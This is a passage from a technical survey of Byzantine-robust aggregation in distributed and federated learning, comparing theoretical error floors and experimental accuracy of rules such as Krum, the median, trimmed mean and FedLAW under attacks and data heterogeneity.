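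A stronger assumption about the data can lower the floor. In the first example, the 4 unusual workers lie 9/13 from the honest mean when they are honest, while G is only 6/13. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, rule out very unusual workers by requiring every honest gradient to lie within ζ of ∇F. The best possible squared gradient is then of order (f/n)²ζ² instead of (f/n)G². With 1% Byzantine workers and ζ = 2G, the squared floor falls from 0.01G² to 0.0004G², ignoring constants. They found ζ to be roughly one to three times G for several neural networks.

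Their method, Momentum Screening, reaches this order for non-convex losses. The server keeps a worker's momentum vector only if at least half of all the momentum vectors lie within a set radius of it, then averages the vectors it kept. The method doesn't require f, but it needs a radius that suits the noise and the differences between workers' data.

### Treating the rule as an inexact gradient

The derivation of the floor used only one fact about Byzantine workers, the bound on the squared error in step 2. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* turns this into a general method. An inexact gradient is any estimate whose squared error is at most ζ² + α‖∇F‖². A robust rule produces one with ζ² = κG² and α = κB², so existing theorems about inexact gradients apply to Byzantine workers. Yin and colleagues took a similar view in 2019, but only for a fixed error.

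This approach loses little. For strongly convex losses, a standard theorem about inexact gradients gives an error floor of the best possible order if κ is of order f/n and B is small enough. The server needs to know which worker sent which gradient to remove the effect of noise, but not to reach this floor.

The paper also improves κ with a rule related to centered clipping, for which κ is at most 2f/(n − 3f). With 17 workers, one of them Byzantine, this bound is 0.14, compared with 0.46 for the improved MultiKrum bound. No rule can achieve a κ below 0.07 in this case. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, the new rule's bound is 1.6, no better than the marginal median.

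Accelerated gradient methods, which reuse the direction of earlier steps, fit into the same framework. Let c be the ratio of a strongly convex loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to c, while accelerated methods need a number proportional to √c, or about a tenth as many for c = 100. But the accelerated method in the paper requires κB² to be at most of order 1/√c, while ordinary gradient descent only needs it to be below 1. In the worst case for B, the tolerable Byzantine share falls from order 1/c to order 1/c^1.5, or from about 1% to 0.1% for c = 100, ignoring constants. These results are for strongly convex losses and don't carry over directly to neural networks.

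### Adding mini-batch noise

When workers use mini-batches, noise spreads the honest gradients further apart. The mean squared distance between them then depends on G² + B²‖∇F‖² + σ², and the rule's error grows with that sum. Ruan and colleagues proved bounds for this case in April 2026, for non-convex losses and any rule with coefficient κ. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the expected squared gradient, averaged over T rounds, approaches a floor at rate 1/√T.

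| | Order of the floor |
|---|---|
| Without momentum | (κσ² + κG²)/(1 − κB²) |
| With worker momentum | κG²/(1 − κB²) |

So momentum removes the part of the floor that comes from noise but leaves the part that comes from data. (One displayed formula in the paper has G and B the wrong way round for the momentum case. The theorems and their proofs give the version in the table.)

The table omits constant factors, and the one for momentum is large. The full theorem for momentum requires κB² to be less than 1/56, and its floor is 56κG²/(1 − 56κB²). For the marginal median with κ = 1.6 and B = 0, the gradient norm may therefore stay as high as 9.5G, compared with 1.26G for exact gradients. Without momentum, the constant is close to 1 when the learning rate is small, so by these formulas momentum improves the guarantee only if σ is more than about 7.4 times G.

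This is probably a weakness of the proof. Averaging past gradients can't increase the part of the spread that G bounds. If the learning rate falls faster than 1 − β, where β is the momentum parameter, the momentum's noise and lag both disappear. For B = 0, the floor should then approach κG², as with exact gradients. Ruan and colleagues note that other parameter choices relax the condition on κB² to 1/28.

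### Are these floors real?

To show that their upper bound is tight, Ruan and colleagues constructed a rule that makes the largest error its coefficient allows, always in the same direction. For example, two workers with losses ½x² + x and ½x² − x have gradients x + 1 and x − 1, so the mean is x and the spread is 1. A rule with κ = 1 may output x − 1 in every round. Even without an attack, training then settles at x = 1, where the true gradient is 1, instead of at the minimum, x = 0.

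For B = 0, this proves the floor up to a constant. The published proof doesn't show that the floor grows without limit as κB² approaches 1, because in its example the squared gradient where training settles never exceeds about 14κG², while the upper bound goes to infinity.

The paper's synthetic experiment provides the setup the proof needs. It uses three groups of honest workers whose gradients have a variance of exactly G² + B²‖∇F‖² at every point. If the aggregation rule's error is always as large as allowed and in the same direction, training stops where the error cancels the gradient, so ‖∇F‖² = κ(G² + B²‖∇F‖²). Solving this gives ‖∇F‖² = κG²/(1 − κB²), which equals the upper bound for exact gradients. The experiment showed the final error increasing with both κ and B, but it kept κB² below 0.47, so it didn't test values near 1.

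The lower bound for noise has a similar gap. It also uses two honest workers, with random errors of +σ or −σ, and the aggregation rule adds a bias whenever the errors differ. This proves that training without momentum has an error floor of order κσ², but not that the floor grows as κB² approaches 1.

Both lower bounds concern a constructed rule. They show that no better theorem can hold for every rule with a given κ, but Krum or the marginal median might still do better than their coefficients suggest. The limit of Allouah and colleagues applies to every algorithm, including Krum, but it is much lower. For 17 workers with 4 Byzantine and B = 0, their lower bound on the squared gradient is at least 0.11G², while the median's upper bound is 1.6G².

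When B = 0, Krum, MultiKrum and the medians have an error floor of κG², where κ is the rule's true coefficient. To see why, suppose each honest worker i has the loss ½‖x − cᵢ‖² for some fixed point cᵢ, and each Byzantine worker sends x − c for a fixed point c of its choice. Moving x shifts all the vectors equally, so these rules make the same choice in every round. They always output x − a for some fixed point a, and training converges to a, where the honest gradient equals the rule's error. The adversary can therefore choose the arrangement of vectors that causes the largest error in a single round and cause that same error in every round.

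For the marginal median, the worst arrangement is the earlier one with 8 ones and 9 zeros, where 4 of the zeros are false. Training then ends at 0, where the gradient has length 1.26G, as in the table of floors. For Krum, the arrangement behind its lower bound of 3.57 keeps the gradient's length at about 1.9G in a model with at least nine parameters. The floors for these rules are therefore not just a product of loose proofs, although ordinary data may be much less harmful than these examples.

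### Tests that separate noise from data

Ruan and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, varying the two sources of disagreement separately. They divided the images among workers using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of splitting classes at random. A parameter of 0.1 gives most workers only a few digits, while 10 gives them similar mixtures. They controlled the noise through the batch size, using 1 image for high noise and 64 for low noise. They tested MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and both medians, and compared them with the plain average of the honest workers' momentum.

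Without an attack, the results agreed with the bounds. When workers held different data and used large batches, momentum made almost no difference, and all the rules did worse than averaging. When workers held similar data and used batches of one image, momentum brought the rules from much worse than averaging to about as good.

In the next experiments, 4 of the 17 workers were Byzantine, and the workers held different data and used small batches. Momentum helped against all three attacks (flipped labels, reversed gradients and the small coordinated shift), but a gap to the honest average remained. The pattern was the same for a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and batches of four. These tests measured loss and accuracy instead of the gradient, so they support dividing the error into two kinds but do not confirm the size of either.

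### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

The gap in the runs without an attack comes from tolerating Byzantine workers. In the example with 13 workers at 0 and 4 at 1, a rule that tolerates 4 Byzantine workers ignores the 4 workers at 1 even if all 17 are honest, so training ends at 0 instead of 4/17. The squared gradient at 0 is 4/13 of the variance of the workers' gradients.

*On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) gives a general lower bound on this error. Even when none of the n workers is Byzantine, a rule that tolerates f Byzantine workers has a worst-case squared error of at least f/(n − f) times the variance. The trimmed mean achieves this bound, which is 0.31 times the variance for n = 17 and f = 4. The marginal median's worst-case error with 17 workers is 8/9 of the variance, because when nine workers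 send one value and eight send another, the median is the value sent by the nine. This error stays the same even if the server expects only one Byzantine worker.

Preparing for f̂ Byzantine workers when there are only f weakens the limit on κ, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* also works out what a wrong guess costs over a whole training run. Its setting is federated learning, where workers, called clients, keep their own data and often take many training steps between messages. If f̂ is too low, training can diverge. A trimmed mean that removes three values from each end lets one through when four clients send the same enormous number. If f̂ is at least f, the squared gradient can stay at or above

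f̂G² / (n − f − f̂)

even if the Byzantine clients behave honestly. With 16 clients and none Byzantine, raising f̂ from 4 to 7 increases this floor from 0.33G² to 0.78G². The best rules have a floor of the same order, so choosing a better rule can't remove the cost of guessing too high.

The paper tested this by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean for aggregation. Byzantine clients sent random vectors. "Different" and "similar" data again mean Dirichlet parameters of 0.1 and 10.

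| f̂ | No Byzantine, different data | No Byzantine, similar data | 4 Byzantine, different data | 4 Byzantine, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one was far worse than overestimating it by three. But when the clients' data differed, preparing for seven attackers that didn't exist lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when the data were similar.

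In the row for f̂ = 4, accuracy with different data was, oddly, higher with four Byzantine clients than with none. The trimmed mean always discards eight values per coordinate here. When some of the values are large and random, it probably discards those first and keeps a larger share of the honest ones. The result also shows that the attack was mild, and a more sophisticated one would have been harder for the trimmed mean to filter out.

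### Krum, the median and Bulyan on very different data

Differences between clients' data harm Krum the most because it uses only one client's update. *SpectralKrum* tested Krum on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network and 100 clients, whose data followed a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1. Each round used 10 clients, 2 of them malicious in the runs under attack. The table shows accuracy averaged over all rounds, which is lower than final accuracy. In the steering attack, malicious clients push the model in a harmful direction while imitating the pattern of past updates.

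| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Reversed gradients | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8% | 27.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Bulyan | 39.0% | 37.3% | 41.4% | 40.8% |
| Marginal median | 48.0% | 47.7% | 43.6% | 35.7% |
| MultiKrum | 51.7% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 55.8% | 49.1% | 45.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 39.6% |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 39.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

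Krum's accuracy was almost the same with and without an attack, but it was low because Krum used the update from a single client in each round, and that client had data from only a few classes. MultiKrum was nearly as steady and about twice as accurate. The geometric median was the most accurate without an attack, but its accuracy fell 18 points under steering.

The comparison omits plain averaging, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the robust rules lose in total. It is also slightly unfair to Bulyan, which needed at least eleven clients but had ten. SpectralKrum, which compares updates only in the directions that past updates took, was not clearly better than MultiKrum in any of these columns.

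Another approach is to learn how much weight each client deserves. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, proposed a method called FedLAW that does this in each round:

1. The server collects the clients' gradients and computes a trial model with the current weights.
2. The clients report their losses and gradients at the trial model.
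3. The server adjusts the weights to lower the weighted loss. It limits each weight and sets all but a fixed number of them to zero.
4. It uses the new weights to update the model.

Each update therefore takes two exchanges with the clients. The number of non-zero weights corresponds to n − f in Krum, so this method also depends on an estimate of f.

The tests used 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious. Each image went to the group of clients assigned to its class with probability 0.6 or 0.9, and the higher value made the data differ more between groups. On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, 40% malicious clients and a probability of 0.6, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy and Bulyan, the second best, reached 62.2%. With reversed gradients and a probability of 0.9, FedLAW reached 59.4% and the best older rule 56.2%, while versions of the geometric median and centered clipping diverged. Against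 the small coordinated shift, FedLAW did only about as well as the strongest older rules.

Bulyan's second place is surprising because its theory requires at least 323 clients to tolerate 80 malicious ones, and this experiment had only 200. The original algorithm would have to average n − 4f = −120 values per coordinate, so the researchers must have used a lower f or a modified version.

Good results under the usual attacks may also overstate how safe a rule is. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) revisited two attacks from 2019, the small coordinated shift and the reversed mean, which were designed for workers with similar data. When adjusted for the larger spread of gradients that comes from different data, both became much more effective and often did more damage than attacks designed for workers with different data.
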